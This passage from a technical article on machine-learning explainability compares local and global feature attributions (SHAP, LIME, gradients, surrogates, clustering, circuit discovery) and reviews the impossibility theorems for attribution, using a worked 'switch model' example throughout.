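| Pneumonia risk | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Credit (FICO) | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The rows use different units, so values can only be compared within a row. The fitted curves came closest to the network on every dataset, as expected, because the fitting procedure minimises this gap. But even they matched the network poorly on bicycle rentals, where the gap was more than twice the network's own error of 0.38 against the actual rentals. A network with a single layer of eight units was easier to imitate, with a gap of 0.64, but less accurate, with an error of 0.60.

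Interactions between features account for part of the gap. Demand for bicycles peaks during the morning and evening commutes on working days and in the middle of the day at weekends, so a single curve for the hour can only average the two patterns. Adding pairwise terms to the surrogate cut its error against the actual rentals from 0.98 to 0.60.

Tan and colleagues isolated the effect with synthetic data. When the network had learned a purely additive function, the tree-based surrogate's gap was 0.08. When they added three interaction terms to the function and retrained the network, the gap grew to 0.35. One of the added terms was x1·x2, with both features averaging zero. This term left the curve for x2 unchanged, just as the switch's effect does not appear in its own partial dependence curve.

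On the pneumonia and credit data, the additive surrogates ranked cases about as accurately as the networks did. The surrogates' predictions for individual people may still differ from the networks', but the similar accuracy raises the question of whether a network is necessary for these tasks. An additive model trained directly on the data would have an exact global explanation.

Correlated features make the curves harder to interpret. In another experiment, Tan, Hooker and colleagues doubled the recorded rentals at temperatures between 15 and 18 degrees and retrained the network. The surrogate had a bump in its temperature curve, but also in its curve for "feeling" temperature, which they had not altered and which has a correlation of 0.988 with temperature. The two curves may still describe the network correctly, since it could have learned the change from either feature.

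The same paper reports a user study of whether people could use such summaries. In its main comparison, 24 people with some training in machine learning used either five additive curves or a decision tree of depth four. Of those with the curves, 45% ranked all five features correctly and 33% found an error in the data, compared with 0% and 8% of those with the tree. A tree needed 64 leaves to match the fidelity of the full additive surrogate. The study is limited evidence that additive curves are readable, because the groups were small. It does not show that readers understood the network, because the correct ranking came from the explanations themselves.

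### Is the local or the global question harder to compute?

In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) compare local and global explanations by how much computation an exact answer requires. They study yes-or-no classifiers with binary features. They call a set of features a local sufficient reason if fixing those features at their values in one input guarantees the classifier's answer, whatever values the other features take. A global sufficient reason must do this for every input.

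Suppose the switch model answers "yes" when its output is positive. At A, knowing x1 and s guarantees a "yes", because the model returns x1, which is positive. Knowing x1 and x2 also guarantees it, because both are positive, so the switch makes no difference. A therefore has two smallest sufficient reasons, which are equally correct. Across all inputs, only the full set of three features is sufficient. Bassan and colleagues prove more generally that a single input can have exponentially many minimal sufficient reasons, but a classifier that does not always give the same answer has exactly one minimal global sufficient reason, which consists of every feature that affects the answer at some input.

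The number of candidates influences how hard it is to find a smallest sufficient reason:

| Model | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | Polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | Polynomial time |
| Neural network | Σ2P-complete | coNP-complete |

A polynomial-time problem has an efficient algorithm. Most researchers believe that NP-complete and coNP-complete problems have no efficient algorithm that works in every case, and that Σ2P-complete problems are harder still. In practice, an analyst can use a verifier, a program that proves whether a network's answer can change within a given set of inputs. Solving the global problem for a network takes a number of verifier calls proportional to the number of features, while solving the local one can take exponentially many.

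Linear classifiers reverse the order, with local explanations easier to compute than global ones. For one input, each feature's contribution to the score can be calculated directly, so an algorithm can pick the largest contributions first. For all inputs, it has to determine whether any combination of the other features brings the score close enough to the threshold for one more feature to change the classification, which is a version of the computationally hard subset-sum problem. A linear model's single list of coefficients still explains the score for every input, but not the yes-or-no classification.

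The result for networks is weaker support for global explanation than it first appears, because the global answer contains less. It only lists the features that the network ever uses, which for the switch model are x1, x2 and s. Whether the local or global problem is harder also depends on the question. Checking whether changing one feature alone can flip a network's answer takes polynomial time for one input but is coNP-complete for all inputs. Counting how many ways of filling in the unknown features preserve the answer, which is the closest of these problems to masking, is equally hard locally and globally for each type of model.

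*Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) shows that even additive models can be hard to explain. If each feature has only a few possible values, an algorithm can compute the Shapley values of an additive score in polynomial time. But if a threshold turns the score into a yes-or-no answer, the same task becomes #P-complete, a class of counting problems that researchers believe are harder than Σ2P. The threshold introduces interactions, because a feature can change the answer only if the others have brought the score near the threshold.

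*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) considers networks built as a sum of smaller networks. If each part receives a single feature, finding the smallest local sufficient reason takes a number of verifier calls proportional to the number of features. If parts may receive several features, the problem is as hard as for an unrestricted network, even when the number of features per part is capped. The theorem does not establish how low that cap can be, so it is unknown from this result whether pairs of features are enough to make the problem hard. The hardness result also describes the worst case. The paper gives efficient methods for networks whose interactions are sparse, and for a stricter guarantee that lets each part fill in a shared unknown feature independently. On nine benchmarks, these methods found much smaller guaranteed explanations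 than the usual approach of removing one feature at a time.

### When is a global summary adequate?

An average can be the right answer to a question about the whole population even if it is wrong for every individual. If x1 rises by 0.1 at every input of the switch model, the average output rises by 0.05, as the global slope of 0.5 implies. But that slope gives the wrong prediction for every single input, because each output either rises by 0.1 or does not change.

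A surrogate can have high average fidelity and still have this problem. Suppose s is −1 for 99% of inputs. The best linear surrogate is then 0.99·x1 + 0.01·x2, which explains 98% of the variance. For the other 1% of inputs, the model returns x2, but the surrogate depends almost entirely on x1, and its mean squared error is about twice that of always predicting zero. An auditor concerned about a small group has to measure fidelity within that group, because overall fidelity can be high even when the surrogate fails completely for the group.

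Some questions that sound global are about every input. For example, regulations may require a credit score to only rise or only fall as a certain feature increases. Tan, Caruana and colleagues used their additive curves to check 16 such features in a network trained on the FICO credit data. Fifteen had the expected shape, but the curve for months since the most recent account opened rose where it should have fallen. They then varied this feature in the network itself and found that predictions increased for 70% of cases.

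The curve revealed a real fault, but it could not show that the other 30% were free of it. The 15 reassuring curves have the same limitation. A falling curve would prove that the score falls for every applicant if the model were additive, but in a network with interactions it shows only that the score falls on average. The auditor needs single-input curves to look for exceptions, or a verifier to rule them out.

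## What is lost when local explanations are averaged into a global one?

An analyst who has explained every prediction in a dataset can combine the results into a global explanation. The usual way is to average the size of each feature's SHAP values:

Ij = (|φ1j| + |φ2j| + … + |φnj|) / n

Here n is the number of inputs and φij is the SHAP value of feature j at input i. Sorting the features by Ij gives the bar chart that the standard SHAP software provides as its global view. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020), which introduced SAGE, calls this ranking a heuristic use of SHAP, but it remains routine in science. For example, *Decoding Extrahepatic Targeting of Lipid Nanoparticles with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2026) ranks the properties of drug-carrying particles this way for three models and merges the rankings.

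Analysts drop the signs because the signed values cancel. With marginal filling, swapping an input with a reference case reverses the sign of every Shapley value. If the analyst averages over the same data that serve as the reference, each value therefore has an equal and opposite partner, and every feature of every model averages zero. Here are the averages for the switch model:

| Average over | x1 | x2 | s |
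|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs, with signs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All inputs, without signs | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.167 |
| Inputs with s = −1, without signs | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.167 |
| Inputs with s = +1, without signs | 0.125 | 0.375 | 0.167 |

The second row, the usual bar chart, correctly gives the switch some importance, unlike the flat partial dependence curve for s. But it doesn't show whether raising x1 raises or lowers the output, or that the model uses x1 and x2 on different inputs. The linear model x1/2 + x2/2 + s/6 has the same bars, even though it has no interactions and uses all three features on every input. An analyst could tell the models apart from the last two rows, because the linear model's bars don't change with the switch. Those rows can't be recovered from the averages alone, because averaging each feature separately discards the fact that x1 tends to have large SHAP values where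 x2 has small ones.

The root mean square, used in *CIMLA* (2023), has the same problem. It squares the values, averages them and takes the square root. For a linear model with independent features scaled to unit variance, this gives the absolute value of each coefficient. For the switch model it gives (0.32, 0.32, 0.20), which ranks the features in the same order as before.

### Adding direction back

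A feature can also rank highly without any overall direction. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *φ-Table* with a model that adds a multiple of x1² to a multiple of x2, where x1 is symmetric around zero. If the coefficient on x1² is large enough, x1 has a higher mean absolute SHAP value than x2. But its slope in the best linear surrogate is zero, because the output rises as x1 moves away from zero in either direction.

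Their remedy is to add columns to the table of SHAP scores. They choose the features with the highest scores, fit a linear surrogate to the model's outputs and report each feature's coefficient and standard error next to its SHAP score. They also report the surrogate's fidelity, which is the share of the output's variance that it explains, and how much the coefficients change when they resample the data. For the switch model, these columns would give the global surrogate 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2. The table would still omit the interactions with the switch, but the fidelity of 0.5 would show that the surrogate leaves half of the output's variance unexplained.

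### Can a feature with a score of zero be dropped?

Analysts often use the bar chart to decide which features to discard. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can go wrong even if a feature's SHAP value is exactly zero on every input in the data. Their example is a model on ring-shaped data, but a smaller one works the same way. Suppose that the data contain only four equally common cases of (x1, x2), namely (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and that the model is

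f = x1 · (1 − 4·x2²).

In all four cases, the model returns exactly x1, and its average output is 0. At (1, 0), revealing x1 first moves the expected output from 0 to −1, because marginal filling sets x2 to 1 or −1 half of the time, and the model then returns −3. Revealing x1 after x2 moves the output from 0 to 1. The two changes cancel, so x1 gets a Shapley value of 0. The same happens at (−1, 0) with the signs reversed. In the other two cases, x1 makes no difference in either order. The bar for x1 is therefore 0 and the bar for x2 is 0.5, even though the model's output on the data equals x1.

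Marginal filling causes the problem by creating combinations, such as (1, 1), that never occur in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues solve this by shuffling each column of the data independently before computing the SHAP values, so that the average covers those combinations too. They prove that a feature whose SHAP value is zero on all of these combinations doesn't affect the model's output on them and can be safely discarded. They extend the result to small averages and to KernelSHAP, even when it approximates the true Shapley values poorly.

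In the example, x1 and x2 both score 0.5 after shuffling, so an analyst would keep both, even though x2 matters only on impossible inputs. Shuffling thus makes it safe to act on a low score, but a high score may still reflect behaviour that no real case will trigger.

### Other summaries of the same values

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, studied how much the ranking depends on the choice of summary. They interviewed ten developers who used explanation tools, and all ten relied on the mean absolute ranking somewhere in their work, although some knew that it could hide rare but large effects. The researchers then compared four summaries of the same SHAP values:

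- the mean absolute value
- the range, from the lowest value to the highest
- the typical range, from the 5th percentile to the 95th
- the share of inputs for which the feature is among the top three

One model used US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000, and another used a health survey to predict risk of death. In the census model, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extreme losses. Capital gain had a higher mean than weekly hours (0.73 versus 0.43), but it was among the top three features for only 20% of people, compared with 34% for hours.

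Seven of the developers then examined one of the models, first with the usual bar chart and afterwards with all four charts. Most of them looked for features whose rank changed between charts and tried to find out why. One noticed a group of patients with unrealistic diastolic blood pressure, below 20, which pointed to an error in the data. As Okeson and colleagues had hoped, the developers became less sure of what the model had learned, but they worried that comparing charts would take too long. The study is small, and everyone saw the single chart first, so it doesn't establish that four charts lead to better decisions. The researchers' advice to compare several summaries is still sensible for finding outliers and small groups. It wouldn't help with the switch model, where x1 and x2 tie on all four summaries, because each summary describes only one feature at a time.

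*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) compared attribution methods instead of summaries, ranking features by mean absolute contribution on five tabular datasets. Rankings from different methods had average correlations of 0.91 to 0.93, and the lowest was 0.76, for bicycle rentals. The paper notes that methods can agree on rankings without agreeing on local attributions. The switch model and its linear lookalike are an extreme case, because their rankings are identical but x1's attribution at A is 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other.

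With text, the analyst must also decide how to treat words that are missing from most documents. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) uses "anchors", words that usually preserve a classifier's decision when the rest of the document changes at random. For one class of toy reviews, averaging over a word's occurrences favoured rare words such as "narrower" and "tipping", which can reach the top score after appearing once. Ranking by total counts favoured common words such as "it" and "the", which the noisy local method sometimes marks as anchors by mistake. The paper's own rule compares how often a word appears as an anchor with how often it appears otherwise, and it selected words such as "broke" and "waste".

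They tested each list by deleting its top words from the documents and measuring how far the predicted probability of the class fell. Plain averaging did worst. The count-based ranking did about as well as the new rule, even though it included filler words. A list scores well on this test if it contains influential words and loses little for including useless ones, so the test can't show which list is more informative.

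### A test inside a language model

Few studies compare local and averaged attributions with the effect of removing a feature. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, did this inside GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. Their features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents a model's internal activations as a combination of learned directions, only a few of which are active at a time. The autoencoder had 32,768 features.

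The researchers trained two small classifiers, called probes, to predict from these features whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. The linear probe was right 76% of the time, and the neural probe, which used only 116 of the features, was right 74% of the time. The researchers then used SHAP to attribute each probe's output to the features. A feature's local score was its SHAP value for one sentence, and its global score was the average of its signed SHAP values over 2,000 sentences.

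The test used ablation, which means setting a feature's activation to zero and running the rest of the language model. For each of 100 sentences, Xie and Al-Moubayed took the 20 features with the largest local scores and the 20 with the largest global scores, and ablated them one at a time. They measured the effect on GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between scores and effects within each sentence, once for size alone and once with the direction included. The table shows the averages over the 100 sentences:

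| Features compared | Effect | Linear probe, local | Linear probe, global | Neural probe, local | Neural probe, global |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | Size | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.345 | −0.223 |
| All candidates | Direction | 0.135 | −0.158 | 0.102 | −0.239 |
| Active only | Size | 0.202 | 0.285 | 0.077 | 0.371 |
| Active only | Direction | 0.144 | −0.311 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

Local scores do better in the first two rows partly for the trivial reason that only they depend on which features are active in the sentence. Most features with high global scores are inactive in any given sentence, and ablating an inactive feature has no effect. The last two rows remove this advantage by comparing only active features. In those rows, local scores no longer rank the size of effects better than global scores, and with the neural probe they rank it clearly worse. Local scores are still better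 on the direction of effects with both probes.

Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction, but the correlations are weak. A rank correlation of 0.144 accounts for only about 2% of the variation in the ranks, so most of the gap comes from global scores that have the wrong direction.

Their definition of the global score probably explains much of this. For the linear probe, a feature's signed average is its weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activation in the 2,000 test sentences and in 100 reference sentences. Both samples come from the same dataset, so the difference is mostly sampling error, and its sign depends largely on which 100 sentences were the reference. The values should average about zero, as in the first row of the switch model's table. All 100 sentences in the test share the same global scores, so a consistent result across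 sentences could still come from one unlucky draw of reference sentences. The neural probe has the same weakness, because positive and negative values also cancel in its signed averages.

A global list can preserve direction if it avoids this cancellation. In a separate test, Xie and Al-Moubayed increased each of the 116 features instead of removing it. The linear probe's plain weights, which are the same for every sentence, had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effects, compared with −0.054 for the averaged SHAP values. The study provides little evidence about the usual bar chart, which averages absolute values.

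Another problem is that SHAP explained the probes, but the ablations changed GPT-2, which doesn't contain the probes and may use the features differently. A perfect explanation of a probe could therefore fail the test. The attributions also described only the last token of the sentence, whereas the ablation removed the feature at every position. The low correlations don't show that SHAP described the probes badly, but they are a reason not to treat a probe's attributions as facts about the language model.

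Averaging made little difference in a further test with a known answer. When the researchers added a short clause with a sentiment word to a neutral sentence, local and global scores were equally good at finding the features that had changed, at 0.792 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted a sentiment word, both were close to chance, at 0.520 and 0.509.

### Choosing representative inputs

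An analyst can show the user a few individual explanations instead of an average. The paper that introduced LIME also proposed a way to choose them, called submodular pick, or SP-LIME. It uses a table of LIME weights, with one row per input and one column per feature. Each feature's importance is the square root of the sum of its absolute weights. SP-LIME looks for a set of inputs, as many as the user has time to read, whose explanations together include the most important features. Finding the best set is computationally hard, so the method adds one input at a time, each time choosing the one that adds the most importance not yet covered. This guarantees at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

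In a test of SP-LIME, crowd workers compared the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting" with a second one trained without many of the misleading words. The first scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on religious and atheist websites. The second scored 88.6% and 69.0%, so choosing by accuracy on the posts would have selected the worse one. Workers read six explanations of each classifier and said which would do better in the real world. They chose correctly more often when SP-LIME had picked the inputs to be explained than when they were picked at random.

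In another experiment, ten workers marked irrelevant words for deletion, and the researchers retrained the classifier separately without each worker's marked words. New workers repeated this on each new classifier for two more rounds. Accuracy on the websites improved more with SP-LIME than with randomly chosen inputs, and each chain of workers removed about 200 words on average, compared with 157 for random inputs. Both experiments compare SP-LIME only with random selection, so they support choosing varied examples but don't show that examples work better than an averaged ranking.

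SP-LIME can succeed or fail on the switch model, depending on LIME's kernel. With a very narrow kernel, an explanation at s = −1 gives x2 no weight, so the second pick has to come from the other branch, and the user sees both kinds of behaviour. With equal weights on all masks, the explanation at A already includes all three features. A second input then adds no coverage, even if the model uses the features differently there. SP-LIME also doesn't report how many inputs each chosen example represents.

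### Grouping similar explanations

Clustering can supply those proportions. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues, 2019) converts each attribution into shares of its total absolute size and measures how differently two attributions rank the features. It then groups the attributions and presents the most central one in each group, along with the group's size.

Their first test is close to the switch model. Only feature A predicts the class for half of the data, and only feature B for the other half. They trained a small network on these data and clustered LIME explanations of 2,000 test cases. In one group of 953 cases, A had a share of 0.93, and in another of 1,047, B had a share of 0.95. An overall average would have given each feature about half. However, the two halves had different ranges of values, from 0 to 2 and from 3 to 5, so clustering the raw inputs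 would also have separated them. The result also depended on the local method. With integrated gradients, which add up slopes along a path from a baseline input, the groups contained 610 and 1,390 cases, and their sizes varied greatly with the baseline.

Lin and Fukuyama (2026), in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, avoided the first problem by simulating data with no visible groups. Inputs mostly belonged to the third of three classes if their first two features had opposite signs, so there were two routes into that class. The mean absolute bar chart correctly ranked those two features highest but did not show the routes. When the researchers clustered a neural network's signed SHAP values, the third class split into two groups, one for each route. Without the signs, which Ibrahim and colleagues discard, the two routes would look much the same.

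When inputs are clustered by their attributions, any faults in the attributions carry over into the clusters. If an analyst sorts the switch model's inputs by whether x1 or x2 has the larger absolute Shapley value, one input in six is assigned to the wrong branch, because the feature the model ignores there has the larger absolute Shapley value. Sorting by narrow-kernel LIME attributions would assign every input correctly, since LIME with a narrow kernel gives the ignored feature zero.

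On real images, clustering has exposed faults that an average would hide. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, point out that a classifier may recognise one ship by its sails and another by its bow, but the average heatmap highlights only the centre of the image. Their method, SpRAy, clusters the heatmaps instead. It found that an older type of image classifier had four ways of recognising a horse, two of which relied on a source tag printed on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse", which confirmed that the classifier used the tag. SpRAy also showed that a neural network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding at the edges of the images, a fault the researchers had missed when inspecting heatmaps by hand.

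A similar problem arises when researchers look for circuits, the parts of a language model that carry out a task. The standard methods score each connection on every example, average the scores and keep the connections that rank highest. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, applied such a method to an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. They measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 matches a model with the whole circuit disabled. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

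| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The averaged circuit performs well on both tasks, so its performance doesn't reveal that it combines two mechanisms. Circuits can also differ between variants of a single task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants and found only 43 in which each variant's circuit also worked for the other. They therefore propose clustering the examples by their scores before averaging, and treat the clusters as hypotheses to test.

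Averaging loses less when the explanations have more in common. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-2's circuits for one task change with the order of the names in the sentence. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traced how a model encodes concepts such as toxicity and also found that the circuits differed from prompt to prompt, but they shared a core. The features that best predicted the probe's output appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. An average over prompts could preserve such a core but would blur the parts that differ.

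## What is lost when the explanation is recomputed for every input?

The much simpler model f = x1 has the same output and slopes as the switch model at input A, and the two match at every other input with s = −1. At B, f = x1 still returns 0.8, while the switch model returns 0.6. Someone who has only the gradient at A can't tell which model produced it, so they can't predict the output at B.

A global surrogate at least gives a prediction for B. The formula 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 predicts 0.7, and a single query to the model shows that this is off by 0.1. The gradient at A implies nothing about B unless the user knows something more about the model. The gradient and the output at A determine the whole model if she knows that it is linear, but they may determine almost nothing about it if she knows only that it is some large network.

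### What an explanation rules out

In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a definition. They start from a class F of models that the user considers possible. Learning the prediction at an input x0 rules out every model with a different output there. Learning the explanation then rules out every model that would have received a different explanation. The explanation is informative if the models left after the second step form a less complex class than those left after the first.

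They measure complexity by how well a class can fit random labels, a quantity known as Rademacher complexity:

R(F) = E[ max over g in F of (1/n) · Σ σi · g(xi) ]

The n points xi come from the data, and each label σi is −1 or +1 with equal probability. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, a class that can fit every set of labels scores 1, while a class with a single function scores 0 because that function's correlation with random labels averages to zero.

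Testing whether the models consistent with an explanation can still fit random labels is stricter than testing whether the explanation rules out any model. For example, the Shapley values at A, (0.6, 0.15, 0.05), rule out f = x1, whose Shapley values there are (0.8, 0, 0). But if the remaining models can still fit random labels as well as before, the user has learned little about how the model behaves on other inputs. An explanation that only repeats the prediction fails even the weaker test, although it is perfectly faithful to the model.

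For linear models, the gradient is informative, because only one linear model has the given output and slopes. For polynomials of any degree, it is not. In one dimension, for example, the polynomials x and 8x³ − x agree at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 but have opposite slopes at 0. The same trick works for any number of points. Adding a multiple of

(x − x0) · (x − x1) · … · (x − xn)

to a polynomial leaves its values at x0 and at all n sampled points unchanged, while the choice of multiple can give it any slope at x0. If some polynomial fitted the labels before the user learned the gradient, another one fits them with the required gradient. Günther and colleagues also require the polynomials to stay between −1 and 1, which takes more care, but the conclusion is the same. They prove a similar result for differentiable functions, where it is enough to alter a function in a tiny region around x0.

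A model can be almost linear and still have an uninformative gradient. The function x + 0.001·sin(10,000·x) never differs from x by more than 0.001, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11.

What makes the gradient informative is a limit on how fast it can change. Günther and colleagues prove this for functions whose slopes are bounded and change by at most β per unit of distance. A standard inequality shows why:

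| f(x) − f(x0) − gradient · (x − x0) | ≤ β · distance² / 2

If the user can tolerate an error of 0.01, the gradient is reliable up to a distance of 0.1 when β is 2, 0.01 when β is 200, and 0.001 when β is 20,000. The gradient counts as informative in all three cases because the definition requires only that complexity fall by some amount. Günther and colleagues acknowledge this and leave measuring the amount of information to future work.

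The theorems therefore don't show that gradients of a large network are useless. A particular network with smooth units and known weights has some finite β over a bounded range of inputs, so it does not belong to a class with no limits. But β may be enormous, and people usually don't report it. In a relu network, the slopes jump at the boundaries between linear regions, so the gradient is exact up to the nearest boundary and may be badly wrong just beyond it. Either way, the user needs a separate measurement of how far from the input the explanation holds.

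Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is also uninformative if the class contains decision trees of every depth, even though SHAP averages over distant inputs. With marginal filling, the Shapley values at x0 depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs at inputs that share at least one feature value with x0. A deep enough tree can put a tiny leaf around each sampled point that excludes all those inputs, so it can fit any labels without changing the Shapley values. The same is true of additive models built from deep trees, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly in such models. For trees of limited depth, SHAP becomes informative once the sample is large enough, because a tree that uses its leaves to fit the labels can't also have the required average output.

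A developer can make an explanation informative by adding a guarantee to it. For example, the developer can supplement the gradient with a radius around the input and a limit on how fast the gradient changes within that radius. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients with this guarantee are informative for all differentiable functions with bounded slopes, although the gradient alone is not. The developer can also describe a region in which every input gets the same classification. This is informative even for trees of any depth, because it rules out every model that classifies part of the region differently.

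Without such additions, they find it "hard to imagine" that current local methods could satisfy the EU AI Act. Whether they are right depends on who receives the explanation. A bank can query its own model as often as it likes, so it is not limited to what a single explanation reveals. A rejected applicant who gets one list of numbers in a letter is much closer to the user the theorems describe.

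### Every explanation has a neighbourhood

The missing guarantee concerns the set of inputs on which the explanation holds. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods already imply such a set. Each method is equivalent to fitting a linear formula to the model over altered copies of the input, and the methods differ in how they alter it and in what the formula has to match:

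| Method | Altered copies of the input | What the formula matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Add vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies) | Add random noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME (LIME with continuous noise) | Add random noise | Outputs |
| Gradient times input | Scale the whole input by almost 1 | Slopes as the input is scaled |
| Integrated gradients | Scale the whole input by 0 to 1 | Slopes as the input is scaled |
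| Occlusion | Set one feature to zero | Change in output |
| LIME | Set random features to zero, LIME kernel | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Set random features to zero, Shapley kernel | Outputs |

LIME and KernelSHAP approximate the model only in a loose sense, because the formula they fit takes the mask as input rather than the feature values. When the model is linear, the methods that add noise recover its coefficients, while the others recover each coefficient multiplied by the corresponding input value.

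No linear formula can match a nonlinear model everywhere, and Han and colleagues derive a "no free lunch" theorem from this. Let d be the smallest worst-case error over all inputs that any formula in the simple class can achieve. Then every explanation from that class, however accurate around x0, has an error of at least d somewhere in another neighbourhood.

To prove this, we can choose the neighbourhood to be the points on a straight line from x0 to the input where the explanation's error is largest. The largest error on this line is the explanation's worst error over all inputs, which is at least d because no formula in the class has a worst error below d.

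For the switch model and linear formulas, d is 1, which is half of the output's whole range. To see this, consider four inputs at which x1 and x2 are 1 and −1 in one order or the other:

| x1 | x2 | s | Switch model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | +1 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The features cancel within the first two rows of the table and within the last two, so any linear formula gives both pairs the same total. The model's totals are 2 and −2, so the formula's four absolute errors must add up to at least 4, and at least one of them must be 1 or more. The formula 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 reaches this minimum because its largest error is exactly 1. The local explanation "the output is x1" has no error when s = −1, but it is off by 2 in the last row.

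The theorem doesn't limit how far away the bad neighbourhood can be. The worst input can lie anywhere in the domain, including among combinations that never occur in practice. The neighbourhood may be a line that crosses the whole domain and has a large error only at its far end. At A, flipping the switch takes the explanation outside the region where it is exact, but its error at B is only 0.2. An error of 1 requires a further change, such as lowering x2 from 0.6 to −0.2. The theorem shows that it makes no sense to look for the best explanation without naming a neighbourhood, but whether a given model's explanations fail on similar inputs has to be measured.

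The choice of neighbourhood also affects tests of explanation methods. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy and then, for 100 test inputs, altered the features that each method ranked least important. If the ranking is good, the prediction should barely change. When they set the features to zero, the methods that mask or scale the input did best. When they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A benchmark that uses only one kind of alteration will therefore favour the methods that use the same kind.

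### The impossibility theorems

Users often take an attribution to show what would happen if a feature changed slightly. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) quotes a study of cancer trials that read Shapley values this way, taking values close to zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measured outcome.

They prove that this kind of inference can fail completely for attributions that are complete and linear. "Complete" means that the attributions add up to the prediction minus the average output over the reference data, a property called local accuracy in SHAP. "Linear" here means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

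Three models that can't be told apart by their Shapley values at A illustrate the problem. Besides the switch model, they are

- a linear model, 0.75·x1 + 0.25·x2 − 0.05·s
- a bent model, 0.75·x1 + u(x2) − 0.05·s, where u(x2) is 0.75 − x2 if x2 is positive and −0.25 otherwise

| Model | Output at A | Shapley values at A | Effect of raising x2 by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0.8 | (0.6, 0.15, 0.05) | 0 |
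| Linear | 0.8 | (0.6, 0.15, 0.05) | +0.025 |
| Bent | 0.8 | (0.6, 0.15, 0.05) | −0.1 |

An applicant who sees a Shapley value of +0.15 for x2 can't tell whether raising x2 would help her, hurt her or do nothing. In the bent model, this value is u(0.6) minus the average of u. The slope of u at 0.6 can be anything, as long as the values of u elsewhere make the average equal to u(0.6) − 0.15.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove this in general. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution, some model has both. The theorem needs two conditions:

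- The reference data must include values of the feature outside the range that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain the chosen behaviour within that range, joined to simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Relu networks of moderate size satisfy this.

Under these conditions, no rule for interpreting the attribution is reliably better than guessing. Suppose a user wants to distinguish models that ignore a small change in x2 from models that respond to it. The rule's specificity is its worst-case probability of correctly recognising a model that ignores the change, and its sensitivity is its worst-case probability of correctly recognising one that responds. By the theorem, the two add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

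The gradient does better on this question if the change is small enough. How small it must be depends on the model and can't be determined from the gradient, so this is consistent with the finding that gradients are uninformative about differentiable functions. Bilodeau and colleagues' formal statement uses one size of change for a whole class of models, which works only if there is a limit on how fast slopes in that class can vary.

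The theorem concerns the worst case, and trained networks may behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider a very simple class of models, a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and x = 1 as the input. They report that the sign of a complete attribution differs from the sign of the slope for more than a quarter of these models. This fraction depends heavily on the reference data. With n = 2 and reference points at −0.8 and 0.8, the signs differ for 31% of models. With 0.8 as the only reference point, they differ for 2%, although this choice also meets the conditions in the proposition. An attribution measured against a nearby reference is much more like a slope.

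### The experiments and the case for direct tests

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and explained 20 test inputs for each network. To establish the correct answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. They then checked if the attributions could predict whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature.

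SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method performed close to random guessing.

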